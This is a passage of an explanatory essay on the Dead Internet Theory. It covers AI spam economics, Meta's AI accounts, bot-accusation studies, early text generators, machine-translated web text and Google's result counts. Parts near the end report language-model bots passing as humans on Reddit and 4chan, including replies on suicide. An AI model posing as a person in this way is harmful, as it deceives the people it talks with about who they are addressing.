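The later version has to explain why thousands of people who have never met would fill the internet with similar material, and its explanation begins with cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that someone who runs a Facebook page can generate pictures for one cent each. Posting 100 of them would cost $1, while hiring an illustrator at $10 a picture would cost $1,000.

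Next, the platform's recommendation feed sorts the pictures. People ignore 99 of them, but some react to the remaining one, so the feed shows it to more people, and eventually it has 50,000 views. For this to happen, the software only has to promote whatever gets a reaction, whether a person or a machine made it.

The operator earns money from a link under the picture to a website full of adverts. One viewer in a hundred follows it, and advertisers pay half a cent for each of those 500 visits, or $2.50 in all, which leaves the operator a profit of $1.50. The platform earns money too, because it shows its own adverts to people who stop to look at the picture.

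Finally, the operator makes the next day's 100 pictures all variations on the one that succeeded, and four of them catch on. Income rises to $10 while the cost is still a dollar. Other operators notice the popular pictures and make their own versions. After a few weeks, a visitor might see the same strange subject on dozens of pages and suspect that somebody is directing them, although each operator has only copied what worked.

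The average profit per picture is *qvka* − *c*, where *q* is the chance that a picture catches on, *v* the views it gets if it does, *k* the share of viewers who follow the link, *a* the advertising income per visit and *c* the cost of making and posting the picture. On the first day *qvka* is 0.01 × 50,000 × 0.01 × $0.005, or 2.5 cents. Any picture that costs less than that is worth posting, even though 99 out of 100 fail. If *c* falls from $10 to one cent, posting pictures therefore goes from losing money to making it, even if viewers' tastes stay the same.

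Mariani thought that making users pay for accounts, as Elon Musk proposed for Twitter, would make large numbers of bots uneconomical. Under the same formula, the effect depends on how often each account posts. Suppose a platform charges $8 a month for an account. An operator who posts 100 pictures a month from it pays an extra eight cents per picture, which is more than the 2.5 cents each picture earns. But an operator who posts 100 pictures a day pays only about a quarter of a cent extra per picture and still makes money. The fee works much better if the platform also limits how often an account can post.

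People were making money in a similar way before language models were widely used. The Conversation's *From shrimp Jesus to fake self-portraits* describes the Macedonian teenagers who posted sensational material about the 2016 US election on Facebook and earned advertising money when users visited their websites. The teenagers did not care who won, but an American who saw their posts could easily have mistaken them for part of a political campaign.

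### Shrimp Jesus

In 2024, Facebook users began seeing pictures of Jesus made partly of shrimp. According to The Conversation's *The ‘dead internet theory’ makes eerie claims about an AI-run web*, some of these AI-generated images drew more than 20,000 likes and comments, and many of the comments said only "Amen". A number of commentators came to see Shrimp Jesus as the symbol of the dead internet. Sommerer called it the messenger for a "fatal system".

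In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (2024), Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, and Josh Goldstein, then at Georgetown University, looked at who was posting such images. They studied 125 Facebook Pages, the public profiles that businesses and creators use, each of which had posted at least 50 AI-generated images. AI-generated houses or cabins appeared on 43 of the Pages, children on 28 and Jesus on 13. One picture, which showed crabs worshipping a crab-like Jesus with the caption "Made it with my own hands!", drew 209,000 reactions.

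In April 2024 the Pages had a median of 81,000 followers and an average of 146,681, which a few very large Pages pulled up. They had about 18 million follows in all, with anyone who followed several Pages counted more than once. Outside researchers can usually see reactions but not views. Facebook does publish view counts for its 20 most viewed posts each quarter, and in the third quarter of 2023 one of them was an AI-generated image of a kitchen, which had 40 million views. DiResta and Goldstein estimate that people saw the images from their sample hundreds of millions of times.

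DiResta and Goldstein found mostly ordinary motives. Spammers used the pictures to attract people and put a link in the first comment, often to a content farm covered in adverts. Scammers tried to sell products that did not exist or to obtain personal details. Other creators posted large numbers of AI images without disclosing that they were AI-generated, but showed no clear sign of manipulation and may have just wanted a following. The researchers inferred these motives from what the Pages did, because they did not interview the operators.

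Each step of the mechanism appears in their evidence. Some Pages uploaded dozens of images a day. Facebook was also showing users more posts from sources they did not follow. These "unconnected" posts rose from 8% of feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. The researchers saw the effect on their own accounts. They explain in The Conversation that within days of when they looked at Pages about AI-generated miniature cows, Facebook was recommending AI-generated images on all sorts of subjects rather than more cows.

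Pages also copied one another. Some with no visible connection used the same captions, such as "This is my first cake! I will be glad for your marks", and some used identical images. Posts with the cake caption gathered more than a million interactions in about three months. Under these conditions, Shrimp Jesus could have appeared without anyone planning it. Operators who tried many religious pictures and many animals would sooner or later have combined them, and they would have learned from the feed which combinations made people stop and look.

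The study did find some coordination. Six Pages, with more than 400,000 followers combined, declared a link to the same company, the "Pil&Pet Corporation", and had operators in Armenia, Georgia and the United States. Fifty Pages had changed their names, and some operators had stolen their Pages. One Page had belonged to a touring rock band with about 9,400 followers. In December 2023 it became "Life Nature" and gained some 300,000 followers within about a week, which DiResta and Goldstein found suspicious. But these are small businesses and frauds, operating on a much smaller scale than a government deceiving the world.

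The study cannot show what share of Facebook was machine-made, because the researchers chose Pages that posted AI images. Many commenters seemed to be real people who congratulated AI-generated children on their supposed paintings, while others warned that the pictures were fake. 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Spam Isn't the 'Dead Internet'* instead uses the term "zombie internet" for this mixture of bots, people and accounts that once belonged to people. The distinction matters to the version without a conspiracy, because the spam business needs real people to eventually see adverts or buy something, unless advertisers can be fooled indefinitely.

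Meta, which owns Facebook, told the researchers in April 2024 that it had acted against inauthentic behaviour on the Pages and made the clickbait websites less prominent. It also planned to label AI images "Made with AI" from May, where it could reliably detect them. AI images were still popular in October, when the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group, examined posts from ten Pages. By then some of the images showed invented people expressing political opinions. A picture of a fake veteran complaining about Pride month had 120,300 likes, comments and shares, and one of another fake veteran, who held a wrongly folded American flag and objected to student loan relief, had 64,875. A picture of a fake man and child with a sign about Kamala Harris had only 3,009. The Center selected the Pages for what they had posted, so its figures show that such images could still be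 popular, but not whether they had become more common.

### Meta's AI accounts

Spammers and scammers post machine-made content on platforms, and in December 2024 Meta described a plan to supply some itself. Connor Hayes, its vice-president of product for generative AI, told the Financial Times that Meta expected AI characters to exist on its platforms "kind of in the same way that accounts do". The characters would have biographies and profile pictures, and would generate and share posts. The plan attracted wide attention in January 2025, when many people compared it to the Dead Internet Theory, and Meta soon removed AI-run accounts from its platforms.

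TikTok also discussed offering virtual influencers to advertising agencies in 2024, and an app called SocialAI, released that September, gave each user a social network where every other account was a bot. Facebook itself can post an AI-written answer in a group if a question goes unanswered for an hour.

These cases are hard to reconcile with a version of the theory in which nobody plans anything, because Meta had a plan. Its plan resembles the one IlluminatiPirate described, in which artificial people keep real ones interested while the company sells advertising. But Meta announced it to a newspaper, and users of SocialAI know they are talking to bots. A company can want more bots for its own reasons without hiding them or coordinating with anyone else.

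### Wrong about the cause, early about the effect

A supporter of the lean version can accept that the internet of 2016 was mostly human and still partly defend the forum posters. *Dream machine* calls the theory of 2021 "an interesting bit of folklore" that did not quite fit reality. Mykonos Ticker's *What to Know About the “Dead Internet” Theory* makes the same point about the technology of the time, when bots already ranked websites and posts but could not generate convincing content. Once cheap tools could, the formulaic stories, repeated posts and fake people that the forum posters had complained about became easy to mass-produce.

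On this argument, the posters had noticed part of what was happening. By 2016 feeds were promoting whatever held people's attention, and content farms and the Macedonian teenagers were already making money from it. People still made most of the content, but they copied whatever the feeds promoted, and the results could look machine-made. IlluminatiPirate inferred that a machine had made them and looked for its owner. A few years later, language models and image generators took over much of the production, for reasons unrelated to the US government.

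It is generous to call the posters "early", since they said that the change had already happened. They also wrongly thought that a powerful few were keeping advanced AI to themselves, whereas the version without a conspiracy depends on almost anyone being able to use it. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If advertising money is the cause, machine-made posts should collect wherever attention earns money, and become rarer on a platform that stops recommending them or cuts off the income. A government trying to control what people think would have good reason to keep posting at a loss.

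## Sceptics and their other explanations for an emptier web

Believers in a plot and supporters of the lean version of the theory both feel that people have gone missing online, and both blame machines. Sceptics accept that the feeling is real, but they think people have moved to places where strangers can't see them, or have begun to write so much alike that they resemble software.

A later article in The Atlantic points out that the internet is larger than ever, with more than 5 billion users, although some of the writers it mentions find it "placeless". Since a shortage of people cannot be the cause, sceptics have to explain why the internet could feel emptier while more people were using it.

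Some of the feeling that the web is emptier may be nostalgia. Outside the Beltway's *The internet isn't dead* quotes an essay that cites a 2015 headline, "The Modern Internet Sucks. Bring Back Geocities", referring to an early host of free personal pages. People were already mourning a better internet before 2016 or 2017, when it supposedly died. The essay compares them to viewers of *Saturday Night Live*, an American comedy programme that critics have regularly pronounced dead since it began in 1975. But people can also be nostalgic for something that really has gone.

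### A few large platforms

In December 2018 a Twitter user named Tom Eastman joked that the internet had become five websites, each full of screenshots from the other four. Edson preserved the joke in *The internet is a group of five websites*. The joke describes people gathering on fewer sites and the same posts circulating on all of them, so somebody bored with one platform finds much the same material on the next.

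The smaller sites that people left can look deserted. Vice's *The internet is dead and you killed it* recalls evenings in the early 2000s when a person might stumble on a blog about vintage cereal boxes and then a page about Dr Pepper. The writer compares today's internet to an abandoned graveyard and blames its users, including the writer. The owner of the cereal blog may now post the same photographs on Instagram, while the old site stays online and its links gradually stop working.

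A forum can go quiet after very few people leave. According to *Only You Can See This*, from the newsletter Limitless, about 90% of the people in almost any online community only watch, and 1% create anything new. By this rule of thumb, a forum with 1,000 members would get its new material from 10 people. If six of them moved to a large platform, the forum would lose most of its new posts but still have 994 members.

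Neither Eastman's joke nor the Vice article measures how attention has shifted between sites, so the size of the effect is uncertain. People moving to larger platforms could explain why users of small, old forums felt deserted, but not why the larger platforms would feel empty too.

### Strangers in place of friends

The large platforms changed what they showed their users. In *How to Blow Up a Timeline*, Wei compares Twitter to a nightclub whose fashionable regulars have left, while the bouncer lets in more and more strangers who come to promote themselves.

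Suppose someone sees 50 posts a day, all from friends, until a redesign replaces 30 of them with popular posts by strangers. The friends may still post as much as before, but the user now sees only 20 of their posts and may assume they have lost interest. The friends get fewer replies, and some of them do stop posting. The strangers have large audiences and are unlikely to answer an unknown follower. The user's feed is as full as before but leads to fewer conversations, even if people wrote every post in it.

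DiResta and Goldstein's figures show this change on Facebook, but the change explains the complaints of 2023 better than those of 2019. In the spring of 2021, a few months after IlluminatiPirate's post, sources that users did not follow still supplied only 8% of feed views. A feed can also push friends' posts below those from pages the user follows, which these figures do not measure.

### The dark forest

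People have also left public platforms by choice. Yancey Strickler, a co-founder of the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, described their departure in his essay *The dark forest theory of the internet*. Metalabel, which presents a collection of writing on the subject, dates the essay to 19 May 2019, four months before the earliest known Dead Internet post.

Strickler took the image from the science fiction of Liu Cixin. Animals in a forest at night keep quiet because predators are about, so the forest seems lifeless. Liu's novels suggest that the universe is silent for the same reason. Strickler thought that advertising, tracking, trolling and hype were having this effect online, driving people to newsletters, podcasts, group chats, private Instagram accounts and invitation-only message boards. Search engines do not index most of these places, and people there don't have to compete for a crowd's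 attention. Strickler sent the essay to a private list of 500 people.

In a later essay, *The blessing and the thirst*, Strickler described the motive as a wish for "maximum digital comfort" rather than the largest possible audience. A careless remark could damage someone's reputation in public but probably not among friends.

Other writers took up the idea. Within a week, Venkatesh Rao had named the private spaces the "cozyweb". Caroline Busta, who spoke to Tiffany about the Dead Internet Theory for The Atlantic, later joined Strickler and Rao in contributing to an anthology about the dark forest.

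The idea offers an ordinary explanation for why the acquaintances described in the 2019 forum post vanished. Someone who moves to a group chat has little reason to announce it to strangers on an imageboard. However, such moves are hard to measure because outsiders cannot count private conversations. Strickler relied on examples and personal experience. A visitor to a silent forum cannot tell whether its users moved somewhere private or never existed.

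Strickler did not expect the public platforms to empty. He warned that if many people left, those who remained would still have nearly as large an audience to influence, and those who had left would have less say in the world they still lived in. *Against the dark forest*, published on wrecka.ge, makes a different criticism, that people who work in technology built the environments everyone is hiding from. Rao has since revised the idea in *Dead forest theory*, where he argues that the private spaces are becoming "causally disconnected" from the public internet as well as hidden from it, so that events in one increasingly have no effect on the other. If so, the public internet might be losing more than Strickler thought.

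### "i hate texting"

The remaining explanation is that people who still post in public copy whatever gets attention. Tiffany began her article with three tweets that show why this copying is easy to mistake for automation.

| Account | Profile picture | Tweet | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| @pixyIuvr | Glowing heart | "i hate texting i just want to hold ur hand" | 16,000 |
| @f41rygf | Pink orb | "i hate texting just come live with me" | Nearly 33,000 |
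| @itspureluv | Pink orb | "i hate texting i just wanna kiss u" | More than 48,000 |

The tweets open with the same three words, all in lower case, and then express a similar wish. The usernames and pictures also follow a pattern. A simple program could produce hundreds of such posts without a language model by filling in the end of the sentence. Some Twitter users therefore pointed to the tweets as possible evidence for the Dead Internet Theory.

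Tiffany described their suspicion without endorsing it, and the similarities do not show who ran the accounts. One operator might have used software, or might have run several accounts by hand to build a following. Three strangers might also have copied a line they had seen succeed. Twitter's records could help distinguish these possibilities, for example by showing whether the accounts shared a network address. Like counts would not help, because people may like a bot's post and can buy likes for a human's.

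People do recycle successful posts. Embedded's *Ask me again how lawyers argue without crying* traces a joke that went viral for at least two people in 2019. One of them reposted it a year later, and it went viral again. The writer had first seen the joke on Tumblr, where it also reappeared in 2019. Such repetition was common enough that in 2020 Twitter began trying to restrict "copypasta", text that users copy and paste. MEL Magazine's *Copypasta Is Vital for a Healthy Internet* objected that the rules against spam would also catch jokes that depend on repetition.

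Feeds can push people towards a formula even when they write every word themselves. In *Wherever I Go ChatGPT Follows Me*, from The Algorithmic Bridge, the writer admits to becoming "a mechanical shadow" on LinkedIn, using one-line paragraphs and a show of glee to get clicks.

Professional writers faced similar pressure long before ChatGPT. Prospect's *Is anyone out there?* (2024) recalls the word "churnalism", which the journalist Nick Davies popularised in a 2008 book. Junior reporters had to produce a story every hour, or even every 45 minutes, by rewriting other people's work. A quick rewrite could bring in as much advertising money as an original investigation. Formulaic writing from 2016 is therefore poor evidence of a machine author. Such writing was also easy to automate later, so a person or a machine could have written a similar article published today.

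### People who mistake other people for bots

If people can write like bots, other users will sometimes accuse them of being bots. *You are a Bot!* (Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner, 2023) was the first large study of such accusations on Twitter. The researchers collected 22.3 million English replies containing the word "bot", sent between April 2007 and December 2022. Two people labelled a random sample of 2,000, and the researchers used the labels to train a language model, which identified about 9.1 million of the replies as accusations.

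Accusations of being a bot made up an average of 17.4% of the collected replies each year before 2017 and 46.3% from 2017 onwards, and their number also rose steeply. The meaning of "bot" changed as well. Until 2016, the words that users associated most closely with it included "software", "script" and "machine". From 2017 they included "troll", "idiot" and "moron", and later "russian" and "chinese". In the early years, people accused accounts that posted the same greeting repeatedly, or companies that sent standard replies to complaints. In 2021, 13 of the 20 largest groups of similar tweets that drew accusations were about politics.

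The researchers used Botometer, a program that estimates how bot-like an account is, to check 13,638 accounts that at least two users had directly called bots. More of them scored low than high, and the average score fell sharply for accounts accused from 2017 onwards. Before 2017, the number of accusers had a weak rank correlation with the Botometer score, 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Afterwards it was 0.08, so being accused by many people was almost no guide to how automated an account looked.

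Low scores do not prove that the accused accounts were human. Botometer makes mistakes, and newer bots may have been better at avoiding detection. In more than a third of the direct accusations, the original tweet or its author was missing. Twitter removes bots that it catches, so the surviving accounts probably included a smaller share of bots than the full set.

IlluminatiPirate's post put the internet's death in 2016 or early 2017, and Twitter users began calling each other bots far more often in 2017. Assenmacher and colleagues connect this change with the attention that bots received after the 2016 US election. Anyone reading Twitter in 2017 would have seen much more talk of bots, whether or not there were more of them.

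Many of these accusations were political. The researchers estimated the politics of 2,670 pairs of American users from the accounts they followed, and found that most accusations went from left-leaning users to right-leaning ones. Users on the left also accused each other more often than users on the right, who rarely did so. In an earlier study that Assenmacher and colleagues describe, Halperin read 525 comments about bots on Israeli politicians' Facebook pages before the 2019 elections, and found partisans using the word to belittle right-wing people.

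Users may call an opponent a bot without meaning it, so experiments are better evidence of what they believe. In *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked 656 participants to tell bots with partisan personas from people on Twitter. Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots, while Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people. Only the Democrats' error would make the internet seem emptier than it was, since the Republicans' error would hide bots.

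*Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) again found partisan errors in an experiment where 619 people tried to distinguish human profiles from bots. A separate survey of 452 Twitter users found that they tended to associate the dangers of bots with their political opponents. When asked how far bots were created to influence Democrats' views, Republicans gave an average rating of 3.88 and Democrats 3.19, according to the paper's appendix. Participants also wanted to avoid bots, so someone who mistakes opponents for bots may avoid real people.

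Assenmacher and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Wischnewski and colleagues tested whether people see accounts they disagree with as bots. Participants as a whole showed no such tendency, but the more experienced Twitter users did, who may have learned to use "bot" as an insult. Exposure to bots may also make misjudgements worse, as Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported from a set of experiments in *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*. A few real bots could therefore damage people's trust in many accounts that are not bots.

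### Whether anything could prove the theory wrong

Sceptics also charge that believers can explain away any evidence against the theory. Boing Boing made fun of this by imagining an internet where every user is an AI that thinks it is fooling all the others. A believer can call anyone who objects a bot. If a missing acquaintance comes back, the believer can say that a bot may be imitating them, and if a platform reports that most of its users are human, that the platform may be part of the plot.

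Among the tweets from 2021, Assenmacher and colleagues found a large group of what they call accusation loops, in which one user calls another a bot and the other returns the accusation. As on Agora Road, neither user can settle the argument by posting another message. They could settle it by meeting in person, but they still would not know whether the other accounts they encounter are bots.

One writer admits in The Algorithmic Bridge to having liked the theory's simplicity. Someone who believes that everything online comes from bots no longer has to wonder whether a person wrote each post, as they would if people and bots were mixed together.

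Supporters of the lean version can reply that this criticism does not apply to them. They expect many people to remain online, so a human objector does not disprove their theory, and the theory does not require platforms to be lying. Researchers can also test it. If cheap tools are the cause, the machine-written share of new pages should have risen after ChatGPT's release, and a flat share would count against the theory.

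The lean version loses this advantage if its supporters never give a quantity or a date. "Machines are displacing people" fits a web that is 5% machine-made as well as one that is 95%. In 2023 Mariani wrote in The New Atlantis that the theory was dangerously close to being "vindicated as the Dead Internet Prophecy", but a prophecy with no deadline can't be proved wrong. Sceptics can be evasive too, if they answer every sign of decline by saying that people have moved somewhere private, which outsiders can't check.

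### What sceptics concede

Sceptics have conceded more to the theory since language models became widely available. In a February 2024 article for the science site IFLScience, James Felton called the theory wrong and objected that bots' share of traffic does not show their share of content. But he accepted that bot-made material was already a problem for search engines and would get worse. He also quoted Marissa Mayer, an early Google employee who later ran Yahoo, as saying that the quality of the internet itself had "taken a hit". Felton ended the article with the words "For now", but maintained that people still produced most content. He gave no count to support this.

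Prospect conceded more seven months later, when it described AI-generated junk on Facebook from entrepreneurs in countries such as India, Vietnam and the Philippines, where advertising money goes further than in Britain. Meta shares advertising revenue with the owners of large pages, so it was paying for some of the material that made its site worse. Some of the comments on these posts came from the compromised accounts of real people, who kept chatting in their local groups without knowing that software was also posting in their names. Anyone who checked such an account would see a real person's history and might wrongly conclude that a person had written the comment.

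Prospect still rejected the idea that everyone had gone. It concluded that the people are "still there, just out of sight", because junk has pushed their work to the margins or behind paywalls. This is close to the lean version. In October 2026 Salon published a commentary headlined "The internet isn’t dead. It’s even worse".

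## Testing the claims made before large language models

A takeover in 2016 or 2017 would have depended on what machines could do then. Public data can also help test the claims that search results ran out, people vanished and 4chan threads came back.

### What programs could write in 2016

The simplest text generator is a template, which works like a form letter. A programmer writes "X beat Y by Z points", and the program replaces X, Y and Z with entries from a table of results. The sentences are grammatical because a person wrote them, but the program can only report what is in the table.

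Article spinning replaces words in an existing article with synonyms so that search engines will not recognise the copy. "The cheap hotel is near the beach" might become "The inexpensive inn is close to the shore". With three choices for each of four words, that sentence has 81 versions. The software ignores context, so it may well replace "the Big Apple" with "the large fruit".

A Markov chain builds new sentences by choosing each word according to the one or two before it. The program first counts which words follow which in a collection of text. If "texting" comes after "I hate" six times out of ten, the program picks "texting" with a probability of 0.6. Short phrases sound natural, but whole sentences drift off topic because words earlier than the last two have no effect on the next one. From 2015, a section of Reddit called r/SubredditSimulator openly ran bots that worked this way, and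 people read it mainly for the nonsense they produced.

Neural networks of the time did somewhat better. A recurrent network processes a text piece by piece and keeps a running summary of what came before. In 2015 hobbyists trained such networks on Shakespeare. The output looked like a play, with speakers' names and plausible spelling, but made little sense. Older information faded from the summary, so the text soon drifted off its subject.

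Large companies also struggled. The Social Science Research Council recounts that Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it had learned to swear and make racist comments. Tay could reply to people, so automated conversation was possible in 2016. But Microsoft could not keep one bot presentable for a day, and the theory requires a very large number of bots that nobody noticed.

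Studies of how social bots worked also found them limited. *Social Bots* (Grimme et al., 2017) concluded that bots could not handle many activities well, and that the most promising way to make them convincing was to have people help run them. *Demystifying Social Bots* (Assenmacher et al., 2020) surveyed bots for sale on the open and dark web, along with a decade of free software. Most of these programs automated particular tasks, such as posting on a schedule, and fell well short of the intelligent bots that other researchers had described. The survey covered what an ordinary buyer could get, so it does not rule out a secret government system.

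The technology that changed this was the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in June 2017. A transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier words in a passage, so it does not have to compress them into a single summary that gradually loses earlier details. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a transformer that could write several connected paragraphs, and it released the full version that November. GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, followed in 2020.

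GPT-2 came too late to have caused a takeover in 2016 or 2017, but people soon tried it out in public. The *‘GPT non-fiction’ directory* on the writer Gwern Branwen's website lists a 2020 upgrade to the bots of r/SubSimulatorGPT2 and a project that submitted machine-written comments to US government websites.

Machines in 2016 could therefore publish enormous amounts of text, but no publicly known program could have carried on much of the web's conversation. The remaining possibility is a program that copied old conversations between people and so did not need to write anything.

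### Automated content that did exist

In 2014 the Associated Press began using software to write short reports on companies' quarterly results. Its output of these reports soon rose from about 300 a quarter to more than 3,000. In 2016 it added minor-league baseball. The software filled templates with data, and the agency labelled the stories as generated by software. Most of the extra reports covered companies whose results the agency had previously ignored, so the software mainly added to what journalists wrote.

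Other automation was less open. In July 2018 the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which investigates online manipulation, found strangers turning its articles into YouTube videos. The lab's *#InfluenceForSale* describes how software copied the text and pictures, added generic music, and either read the words aloud or showed them as subtitles. The videos usually appeared on the same day as the articles. The software also copied the text of supporting links as if it were part of the story, which suggested that no one had edited the videos. Several companies sold programs that could make such videos.

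Some of the channels had many subscribers, yet each video had only a few views. DFRLab suspected the subscribers were fake. It did not know what the channels were for, but thought their owners were probably building an audience to use later. These videos raised the share of content published in 2018 that was machine-made, but they can hardly have changed what people watched.

Machine translation was probably the largest source of automated text. Free translation software has been online since 1997. In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) tried to measure its effect. They began with 32 snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages, collected between December 2017 and February 2020. Earlier researchers had used software to convert sentences from these snapshots into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then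 paired sentences in different languages whose numbers were close.

Thompson and colleagues joined these pairs into larger sets. If "hello" matches "hola" in one pair and "olá" in another, all three go into one set. After removing duplicates, they had 6.4 billion sentences in 2.2 billion sets, covering 90 languages. They then checked samples from eight language pairings with a program that scores translations.

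| Languages in the set | Share of the 6.4 billion sentences | Average translation score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 |
| 3 or 4 | 29.7% | 72.7 |
| 5 to 7 | 15.7% | 70.4 |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 |

Texts that appeared in more languages had worse translations. The researchers took this as strong evidence that software had made most of the translations when a text appeared in many languages, since someone who pays for eight professional translations has no obvious reason to accept worse ones.

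The last three rows add up to 57.1%, the study's headline figure. This is the share of sentences *with at least one translation* that appear in three or more languages, not a share of the whole web. The calculation excludes sentences that exist in only one language, as most English sentences do. Only 9.4% of the English sentences in the snapshots had a match in another language, compared with 17.5% of the French ones. Machines did not write all of the 57.1%, because the sets include original sentences as well as translations, and people wrote some of the translations.

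The effect was much greater in languages with less text online. Sentences in the ten smallest languages appeared in an average of 8.6 languages, compared with 4.0 for the ten largest. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machines had produced most of the translations in these smaller languages and a large fraction of all the text. They could not calculate an exact share for the 36 smallest because nobody had published the total number of sentences.

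The researchers also had linguists sort 10,000 English sentences by topic to see what was being translated. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences from two-language sets, but 40.1% of those from sets of eight or more languages. When the researchers searched online for 100 of the latter, nearly all came from low-quality articles on subjects such as six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no sign of being a translation. Somebody probably published cheap articles in English to earn advertising money, then had software translate them to earn more.

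The figures may be too high or too low. Common Crawl finds new pages by following links, and pages often link to their own translations, so it may collect too many translations. The matching software is also biased towards machine translations over human ones. But it would miss a machine translation if the original was not in the snapshots.

This study is some of the best evidence for the posters' claims, because machines were producing much of the text in some languages before ChatGPT. But they were translating articles, not arguing on imageboards, and English speakers would have seen little of that text.

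Counting other machine-made pages from the period is harder. Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google (2020) came close to trying in *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality*, when they ran software that distinguishes human text from machine text on 500 million web articles. Human raters confirmed that its scores were a good guide to low-quality pages, although nobody had trained it to judge quality. This was useful to a search company, but it also suggests that such software would be a poor way to count machine-written pages from 2016, because it might flag a person's bad writing too.

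### Fluent bots on Reddit and 4chan

In October 2020 a Reddit user wondered in a post how an account called thegentlemetre could write such long replies so fast. Some appeared within a minute of the question, according to Gizmodo. Philip Winston, a writer, saw the post, read more of the account's replies and thought they resembled text from GPT-3.

The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) reports that the bot was active for more than a week on r/AskReddit, a forum with more than 30 million users, and posted about once a minute. *Bot posing as human fooled people on Reddit for an entire week* (Cuthbertson, 2020) says that its subjects included suicide and that some of its posts received hundreds of upvotes. Many readers evidently found nothing wrong with what it wrote.

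The second case took place on 4chan, where the theory had circulated. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about AI, trained a language model on posts from /pol/, the site's politics board, and let it post there. The board shows a flag for the country each user seems to be in, and the bot had the flag of the Seychelles. After 48 hours many users had worked out that the account was a bot, and Kilcher turned it off.

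Most of them had missed nine other bots. The Next Web reports that these had run alongside the first for the previous 24 hours, and that the ten together had posted more than 15,000 replies. By Kilcher's count, that was over 10% of everything posted on /pol/ that day. He then improved the bots and ran them for one more day, which brought the total to more than 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

According to The Gradient, users noticed how often the first bot posted. It also left some replies blank. People on 4chan do this too, but they usually attach a picture, which the bot could not do. Users started whole threads about who was behind it. Fortune (2022) quotes one who was sure that "this is many, a team, and they are here", while others suspected a government agent. Some rejected the idea that it was a bot because it did not talk like one. After Kilcher removed the bots, users kept accusing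 each other of being bots.

For a couple of days, part of 4chan resembled the internet that IlluminatiPirate had described. Users suspected the government, but one man was responsible, and he was making a video. His experiment shows that people can learn little about who runs a crowd of bots by watching it, and that running one took few resources by 2022.

Both bots attracted attention by posting too much, so a more patient operator might have escaped notice. These two cases therefore cannot show how many such bots there were. They do fit the history of the technology, since the Reddit account appeared within months of GPT-3's release. If bots this fluent had filled 4chan in 2016, at least one careless operator would probably have been caught.

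### Google's 942 million results

The "Potemkin village" claim is based on a search for "climate change" in which Google reported 942 million results, but AnonymousNUP, the Agora Road user, could see only 483.

The number of results Google first reports is an estimate. For each word, a search engine keeps a list of the pages that contain it. Reading a whole list for every search would take too long, so the engine reads part of it and scales up the count. In a simplified example, the engine reads 1% of a list, finds 5 million matching pages and reports 500 million. If a harder search makes it read 10% of the list and it finds 60 million, it reports 600 million, although the web has not changed.

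This can produce absurd results. Search Engine Land's *Why Google Can't Count Results Properly* reports that a search for "cars" returned an estimate of 546 million pages. Excluding pages with the word "used" should have lowered the estimate, but raised it to 661 million. Matt Cutts, then head of Google's spam team, explained that the second search made Google look deeper into its lists. Estimates also varied with the language of the search and the Google data centre that handled it.

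Cutts was responding to an earlier conspiracy theory that Google was altering its totals to bury its enemies. He said that better estimates were a low priority, and that Google would rather "debunk the yearly conspiracy theory" than add a disclaimer to every results page. The journalist Danny Sullivan, who wrote the article, thought Google should drop the number if it could not make it accurate. Sullivan had a point, since fewer people would have suspected deception if Google had not displayed such a precise-looking figure.

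The list stops because Google limits its length. Google says on its help page that it generally shows no more than about 40 pages of results for any search, which it considers enough for most research. The limit used to be 1,000 results, and the kottke.org post *Google's search results peg out at ~1000* reported it in April 2003. The limit therefore cannot be a symptom of the internet having died in 2016, as the theory claims.

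Google also leaves out pages that closely resemble ones it has already listed, which is probably why AnonymousNUP's list ended well short of 1,000. The link at the end of the list, which a Reddit user had recommended as a way to find the true number, turns off this filter but not the limit on the list's length.

An older experiment shows that the link is a poor way to count matching pages. In January 2015 Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, searched for the exact phrase "it is you who are mad". Google reported about 2,840,000 results and displayed 40. *A difference of a factor of 70,000* (Davis, 2015) describes a second attempt 18 days later, when Google reported 119,000 results and displayed 28. Clicking the link raised the estimate to 2,760,000 but the number of pages he could see to only 50.

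The 1,000-result limit on the list does not explain why only 50 results appeared. Some of the restored pages were not similar to those already shown. Davis could not explain why Google returned so few results, and the estimate may have been wrong by a factor of tens of thousands. AnonymousNUP was right to distrust the number, but the error is poor evidence of a takeover in 2016, because researchers had been complaining about Google's counts since at least 2005.

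A better test would use narrower searches. If Google had only 483 pages about climate change, then adding "Kenya", "insurance" or "coral" to the search should bring up only pages from those 483. If each search brings up new pages, the first list was only a selection. Anyone can try this, and it does not depend on Google's estimate of the number of results, which Google has moved into a menu and has sometimes stopped showing, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Tests Dropping Results Count After Moving It Under Search Tools*.

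Google leaves much of the web out of its index, the collection of pages it can search. Zyppy's *How Many Pages Is Google’s Search Index Size?* puts the index at 400 billion documents. It quotes Pandurang Nayak, a Google executive, who testified in a US court case that adding data brings diminishing returns while costs keep rising. At some point, Nayak said, "that's where you would stop". Google therefore decides which pages people can find, as the theory's supporters suspect, but its stated reason is cost.

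### Pages that have gone

AnonymousNUP also complained that some of the 483 results led to broken or abandoned sites. This is link rot, the gradual loss of web pages as owners delete them, reorganise their sites or stop paying for hosting.

For the Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears*, Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues (2024) took a random sample of just under a million web pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023, about 90,000 for each year, and tried to open them in October 2023. A quarter of the pages were gone, including 16% that were missing from sites that still worked and 9% whose entire site had disappeared.

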